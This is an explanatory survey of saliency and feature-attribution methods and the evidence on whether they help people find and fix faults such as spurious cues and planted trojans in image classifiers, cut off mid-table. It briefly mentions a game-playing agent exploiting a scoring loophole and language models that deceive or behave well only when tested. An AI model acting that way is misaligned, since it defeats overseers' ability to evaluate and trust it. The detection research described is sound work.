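# Whether saliency and feature-attribution methods help people debug models

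## What attribution maps compute, and why their use in debugging is disputed

Feature-attribution methods are used to explain single outputs of a machine-learning model. Given an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, they assign each pixel or word a number for how much it influenced one output, such as a classifier's score for the label "horse". The result is called an attribution map or saliency map. For images, software usually draws the map as colors laid over the picture.

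Most of the well-known methods appeared between 2013 and 2017, soon after neural networks became the dominant approach to image recognition. Such a network has millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from them why it gave a particular answer.

Researchers hoped that attribution maps would help with debugging, among other uses, because a model can give right answers for a bad reason. Suppose one hospital prints a tag on its X-rays and also treats more pneumonia than its neighbors. A model trained on those images can score well by detecting the tag. The tag is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no connection to the task. If a map put high scores on the tag, a developer could catch the fault before the model reached patients. Researchers disagree about how often maps help in this way, partly because of what the numbers in a map represent.

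### The numbers in a map

For a model f that turns an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a single number f(x), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x) relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents the absence of signal, and for photographs it is often an all-black image.

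The oldest of the common methods leaves the baseline out. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built saliency maps from the plain gradient:

aᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Many implementations take its absolute value.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

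aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program computes the gradient at about 20 to 300 points on the line and averages the results. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one part of an image after another with a gray square and recorded how the output changed. For a patch p, the score is

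aₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced by a reference value)

Five other methods come up often, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes them all in one notation. Guided backpropagation (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM takes the grids of activity in a late layer of an image network, weights each by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up, keeps the positive part and stretches the result over the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backward, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple local surrogate, usually a linear model, whose coefficients become the scores. SHAP can use the same kind of surrogate,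 with weights that make each coefficient a Shapley value, which is the change in output when a feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

These methods can contradict each other on a model small enough to check by hand. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is a standard building block of neural networks, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = [1 − ReLU(1 − x₁)] + 0.1·x₂

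The bracket rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1, then stays at 1. At the input (2, 1), the bracket equals 1 and the other term adds 0.1, so the output is 1.1. At the baseline (0, 0), the output is 0.

Nearly all of the 1.1 comes from x₁, but the gradient is (0, 0.1), because the bracket is flat at x₁ = 2 and a tiny change in x₁ doesn't affect the output. Integrated gradients average the slope along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The slope in x₁ is 1 on the first half of that line, where x₁ is below 1, and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives x₁ a score of 1. The slope in x₂ is 0.1 the whole way, so x₂ scores 0.1, and the scores add up to 1.1, as the method requires. Occlusion gives the same scores, since setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1, from 1.1 to 0.1, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 0.1, to 1.0.

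| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Occlusion, reference (0, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |

So the gradient ranks x₂ first, and the other two methods rank x₁ first. Suppose x₁ is the visibility of the hospital's tag and x₂ is a faint sign of disease. A developer who saw only the gradient would conclude that the model ignores the tag, even though the tag supplies ten elevenths of the score.

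Sundararajan and colleagues used the x₁ part of this function to argue against plain gradients. Their own method, integrated gradients, can also give x₁ a score of 0, as the last row of the table shows. This happens with (1, 0) as the baseline, because the whole path then runs along the flat stretch. The score is correct, but it measures what showing more of the tag adds to an input that already shows it. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence on the baseline with the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients split the credit evenly from the baseline (0, 0) but give all of it to x₂ from the baseline (1, 0). They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

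The methods also disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. This is a problem for debugging because an odd-looking map could come from a faulty model or a misleading method. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that every experimental check they could think of failed to separate the two, so they argued from axioms instead.

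### Four jobs that go by the name of debugging

A claim that maps "help with debugging" can mean that they help people notice that a model is faulty, locate the cause, confirm a suspicion, or repair the model. In the X-ray case, the hospital might notice a fault because accuracy drops at a second site. It would locate the cause by connecting those errors with the tag. It could confirm the connection by covering the tag, or pasting it onto a healthy patient's image, and checking whether the diagnosis changes. It could then repair the model by cropping the images and retraining.

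An attribution map can help most with noticing and locating a fault. It is less necessary for confirming one, because anyone who already suspects that the model relies on the tag can cover it and rerun the model. (Occlusion repeats this test over the whole image.) It therefore matters whether the person using the map already suspects the fault (a known fault) or has had no hint of it (an unknown fault). Success with known faults is weak evidence that maps would help anyone notice an unknown one.

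Some methods for repairing models use attribution maps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe training methods that penalize a model for high attribution scores in regions that an expert considers irrelevant. They also tested a tool that clusters maps to sort training images into those with a spurious cue and those without, so that a repair method can rebalance them. The tool worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images went against the spurious correlation. The repair method that worked most consistently in their comparison adds edited images to the training data and does not require this sorting.

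### Casper's case against attribution

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, criticized this literature in a 2023 series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He judges interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, by its usefulness to engineers. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the AXRP podcast that year, he said it is good for finding bugs and guiding their repair. In *EIS II*, an earlier post in the series, he treated interpretability tools as interchangeable with any other way of doing the same job, so an engineer should read through the training data instead if that works better.

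He argued that researchers rarely put attribution methods through that comparison. They often declare a new method successful after looking at some of its maps, and he named a 2021 paper by Pan and colleagues as an example. Others, such as Ismail and colleagues in the same year, measure a quantity that he thought would not matter to anyone who has to fix a model. He read the results of harder tests as mostly poor. Some maps hardly changed when experimenters randomized the model's weights, and most methods did worse than a blank map on his own benchmark of trojans, which are faults that an experimenter plants in a model on purpose.

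Better methods might fix the poor results, but Casper's deeper objection would apply to them too. An attribution map can show only which parts of a given input mattered for the output, so it gives little help in predicting what the model will do on inputs far from those already tried. For inputs that have been tried, exemplar analysis is simpler. It involves running the model on test examples, looking at what it gets right and wrong, and working out which features go with which behavior. Casper saw no clear way in which maps improve on this. He contrasted them with feature synthesis, which generates new inputs that provoke a chosen response and so can reveal things that no test set contains.

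*EIS II* tells a parable loosely based on Google's 2015 scandal, when users found that its image software labeled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a gifted researcher, traces the neurons responsible and writes a careful paper, but the edit her theory suggests makes the model label gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training data and sees hardly any Black people in it. He suggests adding more, and retraining mostly fixes the problem. The parable is useful for thinking about how to locate and repair a fault, but less so for how to notice one, since users had reported this fault before Alice or Bob started.

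Casper acknowledged that much of this was conjecture. He knew of no paper that compared attribution with exemplar analysis, and thought one could be influential. He granted one exception, Ziegler and colleagues (2022), who had used scores on individual words to help people write inputs that fooled a text classifier, though this took a lot of human labor and only made small changes to an existing example. He thought an automated version might become useful for diagnosis. He asked readers whether they would still defend this line of work, for instance as part of governance under the European Union's data protection law, and whether they knew of any other case in which attribution had been competitive at a task an engineer would want done.

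### What a test score can hide

Defenders of attribution start from the premise that a network can pass its test set without being sound. Casper said the same in the interview with Filan, adding that such tests can even reinforce the biases in a dataset. Delzer and Bender explain that developers usually split one collection of data into training, validation and test sets, so a spurious cue in one is in all three. A model that exploits the cue keeps its high score until it is run on data from another source.

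Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, stamped a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in a dataset, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. On test pictures with the same watermark imbalance, these networks scored an AUROC of 0.92 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), against 0.85 for networks trained without watermarks. On test pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, the first group fell to 0.79 and the second scored 0.87, so choosing between them by the original test score would have meant choosing the faulty networks.

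Maps have exposed faults of this kind that nobody planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used maps to discover that a classifier recognized horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. The tag was in plain view but had gone unnoticed. They point out that people never look exhaustively through a dataset of 9,963 images, which directly answers the advice to inspect examples.

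A second example from the same study shows that people can miss faults when they read maps by eye. A neural network had learned to recognize airplanes partly from the padding that the software adds to make pictures square, which was mostly plain blue around airplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had gone through maps for all 20 classes in the dataset without noticing this. They found it only when a program clustered the maps and the airplane images fell into sharply separate groups. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

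Their third case is easier for Casper to answer. A network playing the video game Pinball had a superhuman score, and its maps stopped marking the flippers during training. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball passed over a scoring switch indefinitely. The researchers investigated because of the maps, but they learned what the network was doing by watching it play. Someone who started by watching a few games might have discovered this without a map.

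Sundararajan and colleagues describe a flaw that is harder to find by looking at outputs. They applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target, and saw that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbors. The map helped them notice the problem, but they found the cause by studying the network's architecture. It did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers and types of bonds always contributed equally. The same paper mentions a question classifier that treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

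*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) also reports, based on LRP-style maps, that reliance on spurious cues is widespread in models trained without labels. Developers often reuse these models as parts of other systems.

This evidence shows that maps can lead people to real faults, but not how often they do, or how many faults the same researchers would have found by spending an afternoon looking through the test images without maps. Some attribution researchers share part of Casper's complaint about evidence. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes most analyses of maps as qualitative, done one image at a time, and dependent on the cue being visible to a human. It proposes ranking image regions by their scores across a whole dataset and comparing the rankings between models, so that the first step doesn't require human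 inspection.

### A middle view, and where the disagreement lies

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two camps. They judge attribution methods helpful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient alone for explaining a model's internal computation. A map can mark the influential region of an image, they write, without showing how the network represents that region or uses it from one layer to the next. They also suggest using attribution to pick out candidate features and then running an experiment, such as removing a feature, to test whether it drives the output. This division of labor fits the four jobs well.

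The survey's claim that attribution is useful for debugging is more compatible with Casper's view than it first looks, because it rests mainly on the methods scaling well and being widely used. Casper could accept both and still ask whether a simpler method works as well. Three points remain in dispute.

One dispute is whether maps reflect what a model relies on. Clark and colleagues computed maps for their cat-and-dog networks with five common methods. A watermark in the test picture scored high whether or not the network had learned to use it as a cue, even if no training picture had contained one. The watermark's presence in the test picture accounted for more than 45% of the variation in its score, while its link to the label during training accounted for at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. A developer who took a high score as proof that the network had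 learned to rely on the watermark would often have been wrong. Some score was arguably deserved, though, because networks trained without the watermark did slightly worse when it appeared.

Another question is whether people with maps find faults that they would otherwise miss. Casper could not find this comparison with exemplar analysis in the literature, and it needs experiments on people as well as on models. The two approaches may also be less opposed than he suggested. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines them by tracing a prediction back to specific regions of specific training images, and presents two cases in which this gave more insight for debugging than maps or training examples alone.

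The last question is whether language models change the answer. Casper's single exception came from text, where a person can read the highlighted word, swap it for another and rerun the model within seconds. But Barez and colleagues worry most about failures such as deception, or good behavior that appears only when a model detects a test, and a score on each word of the prompt does not explain the computation behind either. They add that researchers can apply the same techniques to a model's internal features instead of its inputs, which begins to overlap with studying the model's mechanism.

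## Whether the maps reveal faults planted in image models

If a map reflects what a model relies on, it should change when the model changes, and it should point to a fault that an experimenter has planted. A program can check both without a human user. The tests published between 2018 and 2023 used image classifiers such as Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which are convolutional networks that slide small filters over the picture. Most of the tests used versions trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. The results may not carry over to newer kinds of model.

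### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomization tests. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output down until nothing the network learned is left, and compares the maps from before and after. The other shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. This network memorizes the shuffled labels for more than 95% of its training images but can only guess on new ones. If a method gives much the same map for either of these networks as for the original, they argued, it can't help anyone debug a model.

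Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. When the researchers scrambled the weights, the maps from the two failing methods hardly changed on any network or dataset. When they shuffled the labels, the guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still marked most of the object, so an analyst could have mistaken them for sensible explanations. The label test covered only small pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST).

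With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. Structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look, also stayed fairly high. But the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. The map did depend on the weights, but people looking at it would probably miss the change.

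An integrated gradients map can look the same after a model's weights are scrambled because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1), and suppose their average gradients are (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, −0.4) before scrambling and (−0.6, 0.1, −0.5, 0.4) after. The scores go from (0, 0, 0.5, −0.4) to (0, 0, −0.5, 0.4). Both nonzero scores change sign, but a map of absolute values stays the same. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map. They added that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

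Adebayo and colleagues compared the methods that failed with an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model. For a network with one layer of filters, they showed that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which filter positions around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces outlines.

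### Two replies to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could explain the failures. When the image is a handwritten digit, a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but an untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit because it is the only object in the picture. The two maps would then match even if the method worked perfectly.

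They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label from the espresso's group of categories. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on this task, but highlighted both photographs for an untrained network. In another task, digits shared the picture with rectangles or circles, and the maps marked the digit or the shape depending on which one the network had learned to identify. So guided backpropagation passes the test too, at least judging by example maps. Yona and Greenfeld still agreed that a method is useless for debugging if its maps don't depend on the model, but they worried that the test is too weak to distinguish between the methods in use.

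Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* how weak these checks can be. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, and two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero. A method that ignored the model and output random noise would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradients in these networks are noisy, which helps explain why they score so well.

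Binder and colleagues also questioned how much of the model the scrambling destroys. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights in the upper layers can make the output depend on it. An accurate map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after those weights are scrambled, so some similarity between the two maps is a sign of accuracy. In an occlusion test, they also replaced regions of each image with a blurred copy to see whether a method's scores predicted the change in output. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did much better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, which roughly reverses the earlier ranking.

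Passing a randomization test shows only that a method's map changes when the model does, and a map of random noise would change too. Failing is a reason to distrust the method on similar images, but it doesn't prove that the method ignores the model in general. Neither result shows whether a map would reveal a fault. To test that, researchers need models with known faults.

### Detecting a faulty model versus finding the inputs that set it off

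Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether maps could be used to tell anomalous models from normal ones. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting point, and collected 24 anomalous ones. For a given photograph, their anomaly score is the average distance between the suspect model's map and the 12 normal maps, divided by the average distance among the normal maps. A score well above 1 means the suspect model's map is more unusual than chance differences in training would explain. They averaged this score over 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs and counted a model as detected if its average exceeded that of every normal model.

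Every method detected the models trained on very noisy images and the one trained to rely on shape more than texture. This is a modest result, because these models also did badly on the ordinary test set, where those trained on noisy images got at most 40% right.

The subtler faults were harder to detect. Six models had trojans. Four had learned a spurious cue, because between 10% and 100% of their training images had the class number printed in a corner. Three had been trained without images of a particular class, such as backpacks, and one had been trained on photographs with blurred faces. For these faults, Denain and Steinhardt also ran a localization test. They took 40 normal images and 40 on which the fault changed the model's behavior, and used AUROC to measure how reliably the second group had higher anomaly scores.

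| Planted fault | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Localization AUROC, all four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 4 of 6 detected | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Spurious cue | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.42 to 0.85 |
| Missing class | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.40 to 0.81 |
| Blurred faces | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0.76 to 0.87 |

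Integrated gradients detected only 17% of the trojaned models but picked out the images with triggers almost perfectly. The results differ because the detection test uses ordinary photographs, which do not contain the trigger. A trojaned network processes them much as a normal network would, so its maps look normal. In the localization test, the experimenters add the trigger themselves. A developer who doesn't know that a trojan exists has no images containing the trigger, and has to rely on the kind of comparison that often failed in the detection test. The spurious cue may have been easier to detect with integrated gradients because a network that has learned to rely on a number in the corner can respond unusually to that corner even when it is empty.

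The detection counts also depend on which image network is used to measure the distance between maps. When Denain and Steinhardt switched to a different network, guided backpropagation detected one trojaned model instead of four, and one of the three models with a missing class instead of none. They designed both tests to be easy. The normal models were nearly identical, and half of the trojans affected 30% to 50% of the training data. They therefore treated a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as weak evidence for it.

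Even the near-perfect scores don't show that maps add much. Each map explained the class its own model predicted. On an image with a trigger, the trojaned network almost always gives the wrong answer and the normal networks usually give the right one, so the maps explain different outputs. Comparing the predicted labels would separate most of those images without any maps. The maps did poorly on the missing class, but a table of accuracy by class would reveal that fault because the network's accuracy on that class is zero. For these two faults, the simpler checks that Casper recommends would have worked at least as well, given the same images.

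### Pointing at a trojan's trigger

The benchmark behind Casper's own criticism tests the maps on an easier task. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 by adding small pictures (triggers), such as a smiley face or a clownfish, to a few training images and changing those images' labels. They then tested 16 attribution methods on 100 images that contained a trigger. A perfect map would assign 1 to every trigger pixel and 0 to every other pixel.

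Casper's two published accounts of the results appear to conflict. In *EIS IV: A Spotlight on Feature Attribution/Saliency* (2023), he reported that most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except occlusion almost always lost to a blank map of zeros. The paper reports that most methods struggle to beat the edge detector, and it doesn't mention a blank map.

The paper's appendix explains the difference. The post measured the average absolute difference between each map and the perfect one, and the paper measured the correlation between them. An edge detector marks lines all over a picture, so it has a large average error, and a method can beat it on that measure just by producing a fainter map. Correlation ignores overall brightness, so a fainter map gains no advantage. It also rules out the blank map as a baseline, because correlation with a uniform map is undefined.

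The blank map is surprisingly hard to beat on average error. A trigger of 64×64 pixels fills 8.2% of an image of 224×224. A blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and by 0 on the rest, so its average error is 0.082. A map that scores 1 on the whole trigger and 0.1 everywhere else highlights exactly the right place, but its average error is higher, at 0.1 × 0.918, or 0.092. This is despite its correlation with the perfect map being 1, the highest possible. For scores between 0 and 1, a map has a lower average error than the blank one only if its average score on the trigger is more than 11.25 times its average score elsewhere.

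Doing worse than a blank map is therefore weak evidence against a method. Casper made a similar point in the post: a map doesn't need to match the trigger exactly to alert a person. He also noted that a map marking only a single pixel of the trigger would do better than a blank one.

The comparison with the edge detector is more damaging, because an edge detector has no access to the model. Only occlusion consistently beat it when scored by correlation. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average: plain gradients, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling. All six except plain gradients work by changing the input and rerunning the model. Occlusion may owe part of its lead to covering one block at a time, which produces solid patches of color that resemble a square trigger. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, which lowers their correlation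 even when the brightest specks fall in the right place. Denain and Steinhardt interpret an earlier version of the benchmark as showing that most methods could roughly locate the trigger.

Casper and colleagues warned that occlusion is known to struggle with very small or very large features and with sets of features. They were also unsure how strongly a failure on their benchmark should count against a tool. Trojans are unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. The test also ran every method on images that already contained the trigger, which skips the hardest part of finding an unknown trojan.

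### Do maps follow learned features or striking ones?

In the 2026 watermark study by Clark and colleagues, maps gave a watermark high scores whether or not the network had learned to use it as a cue. The watermarked area scored about twice the picture's average, but the same area scored only about average in the same picture without the watermark. Scores were also high in networks trained with the watermark equally common on cats and dogs. The watermark generally scored highest in networks that had never seen one during training, where a developer would want a map of learned cues to score it lowest.

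In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole pictures, darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these relied heavily on brightness, since their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer correlated with the label. But the share of the map assigned to brightness depended mostly on how bright the test picture was, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness. Of the five methods, only deconvolution, the forerunner of guided backpropagation, did not follow this pattern.

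They also repeated the watermark experiment with the color scale reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same, and the networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP now gave the watermark's area lower scores when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for networks that had seen watermarks in training. The likely reason is the multiplication by the pixel values, which also preserved the bird in the randomization test. Reversing the scale gives the bright watermark low values, which lower its scores when the baseline is zero.

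Clark and colleagues use these results to question the example of the horse classifier and the source tag. The tag was so conspicuous that the map might have highlighted it even if the classifier had not relied on it. If so, the map pointed to a real fault partly by luck, because it would have highlighted a harmless tag just as readily.

The study has two limits. It used the absolute value of every score, which discards the sign, the part of integrated gradients that Adebayo and colleagues found responds to the weights. Its five methods also did not include plain gradients, Grad-CAM or occlusion, which had done best in the earlier tests.

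A small demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) covers two of those three. A network was trained to tell cars from cats using pictures in which every car picture had a white 5×5 marker in the corner. The network got 98% of marked test pictures right but only 63% of unmarked ones. On marked pictures, the highest point of the map fell on the marker 96% of the time for plain gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. On unmarked pictures, it still fell in that corner 56% of the time for plain gradients and 92% for Grad-CAM.

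The figures for unmarked pictures are more interesting because a striking marker can't explain why the map highlights the corner. They also suggest that a map can sometimes reveal a cue on pictures that don't contain it, which proved very difficult in the trojan tests. But the conditions were favorable, since the marker was always in the same place and predicted the label perfectly. The model's 63% accuracy on ordinary pictures would also have alerted any developer who had such pictures to test.

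Another recent paper, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, reports an experiment in which a patch was added to a growing share of the training images of dogs. As that share grew, a larger part of the attribution fell on the patch, as it should if the maps track what the network learned. These maps mark regions of training images, so they are not directly comparable with the others. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarizes maps over segments of many images. On a dataset with planted cues, this method revealed some cues that appeared in only a small fraction of images and barely affected accuracy. Such cues are a better argument for maps than the textbook's marker, because test scores would probably not reveal them.

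Programs can also learn to detect trojans from maps. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes detectors that compute attributions for clean and trojaned models and look for abnormal patterns, without knowing the trigger. Their best AUROC, 0.99, came in a round on models that detect malware in PDF files, so it is not evidence about image models.

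## Whether people using the maps find and fix faults

A map that marks the right pixels helps with debugging only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. The successes researchers cite most often involve image classifiers. These cases differ in whether someone planted the fault and whether anyone first looked at the images without maps.

### Wolves on snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a faulty classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf picture had snow in the background and no husky picture did. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

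They then showed ten pictures and the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. The classifier was right on eight pictures and wrong on a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME maps and answered again.

| | Without maps | With maps |
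|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This study first tried plain inspection, and almost half of the students named snow after seeing only ten pictures. Both errors pointed to the snow, which probably helped. Those students had also guessed at other patterns, and they were more certain once they had maps.

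The maps probably helped the others too, but the study had no group that looked twice without maps. A second look alone might have been enough for some students, and asking people the same question again can suggest that their first answer missed something.

### The tag on the horse pictures

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) reported that a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag that nobody had planted. The better-known paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues came four years later. The 2015 study compared a neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier that summarizes a picture by statistics of its small patches. The two had nearly the same average precision on horses (81.6% and 80.5%), so the researchers had no reason to suspect a fault from the scores. But on one horse picture, the network's map marked the horse, while the older model's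 map marked the bottom-left corner. The researchers looked closely at that corner and found the tag. The same corner stood out when they averaged the maps of many horse pictures.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited pictures to check whether the older model relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the model's "horse" output, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The edits show that the model did rely on the tag, which the map alone could not establish.

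Their clustering program, Spectral Relevance Analysis, shrinks the maps to a common size, measures how similar they are to one another, and groups the similar ones. It estimates the number of groups from gaps between the eigenvalues of a matrix built from those similarities. For the horse pictures it produced four groups:

- a horse and rider
- hurdles and other riding scenery
- the tag in upright pictures
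- the tag in wide pictures

A person can interpret four groups of maps much faster than the whole collection. In this case, though, clustering recovered a fault the researchers already knew about. The new finding from clustering was the padding around airplanes.

The maps revealed a tag that people had missed in years of ordinary use, but a deliberate search might have found it too. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, and they take this as clear evidence that observation without maps does not work. That goes too far, since they don't describe anyone searching the pictures for spurious cues. The tag appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures, so someone who opened 20 of them at random would see it in about four, and would have only about a 1% chance of missing it. They would still have to notice that other classes lack the tag, and suspect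 that a classifier might use it.

### From finding a cue to removing it

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) extended the clustering program to datasets with hundreds of classes and millions of pictures in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Their version scores each class by how cleanly its maps separate into clusters, so a person can start with the most suspicious classes. They also offer two ways to repair the model once someone has identified a cue.

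One way to stop a model from relying on a cue is to add the cue to pictures from other classes and continue training. For the horse classifier, this would mean pasting the tag onto pictures of cars and sheep until the tag no longer predicted the class.

The other needs almost no training and changes the network's internal activations. Let x be the list of activations that a picture produces in one layer. A simple linear classifier, trained to separate pictures with the cue from pictures without it, supplies a direction v of length 1 that represents the cue. If z is the average activation of the clean pictures, the repair replaces x with

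x′ = x − v(vᵀx) + v(vᵀz)

This sets the amount of the cue to its average in clean pictures and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For example, with v = (1, 0) and z = (0.5, 1), the activations (5, 2) become (0.5, 2). Anders and colleagues acknowledge the strong assumption that the network represents everything else at right angles to the cue. If snow and pale fur shared a direction, removing the snow would also remove some of the evidence about the animal.

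Anders and colleagues report that their repairs significantly reduced reliance on spurious cues, including in models trained on ImageNet. The maps mainly helped to find the cue and sort the pictures that contain it. Neither repair uses a map directly, so a developer who had spotted the tag by eye could sort the pictures by hand and apply the same fix.

They are more skeptical of repairs that penalize a model for high attribution scores in the wrong places. Other researchers have shown that a model can be altered to produce almost any map without changing its predictions, so a better-looking map after such a repair doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped using the cue.

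### What testers did with the maps

These successes come mostly from researchers examining their own models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested both the maps and how other people used them.

To test the maps, the researchers pasted birds onto a sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network on these images. The network learned the backgrounds so well that when shown only a sky or forest, it predicted the animal paired with that background 97% of the time. They then used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, to compare the maps from 15 methods with two ideal maps. The strict ideal puts all of the score on the background and none on the animal. The relaxed ideal weights the background by the method's own map of the same background without an animal.

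Similarity to the relaxed ideal ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and the researchers took this as evidence that the maps identify the cue. Similarity to the strict ideal was lower, between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.08 for the other two. Those two had the highest scores on the relaxed ideal. Both are variants of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of a picture. A high relaxed score shows that a method treats the background much as it does when no animal is present, but not that its map would make the whole background stand out to a reader.

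The maps were less useful for mislabeled training pictures. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared each mislabeled picture's map with the map from a network trained on the right label. Similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. A network that has learned to label a particular dog as a bird may still be responding to the dog. Its map would then look much the same, because it shows where the evidence is and not which label the network connects it with.

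In the user study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells image classifiers. They were recruited from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and the maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the model with a spurious cue, each breed was pictured against its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas.

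| Maps shown | Median, normal model | Median, model with the cue | Mean, normal model | Mean, model with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 | 3.88 | 2.35 |
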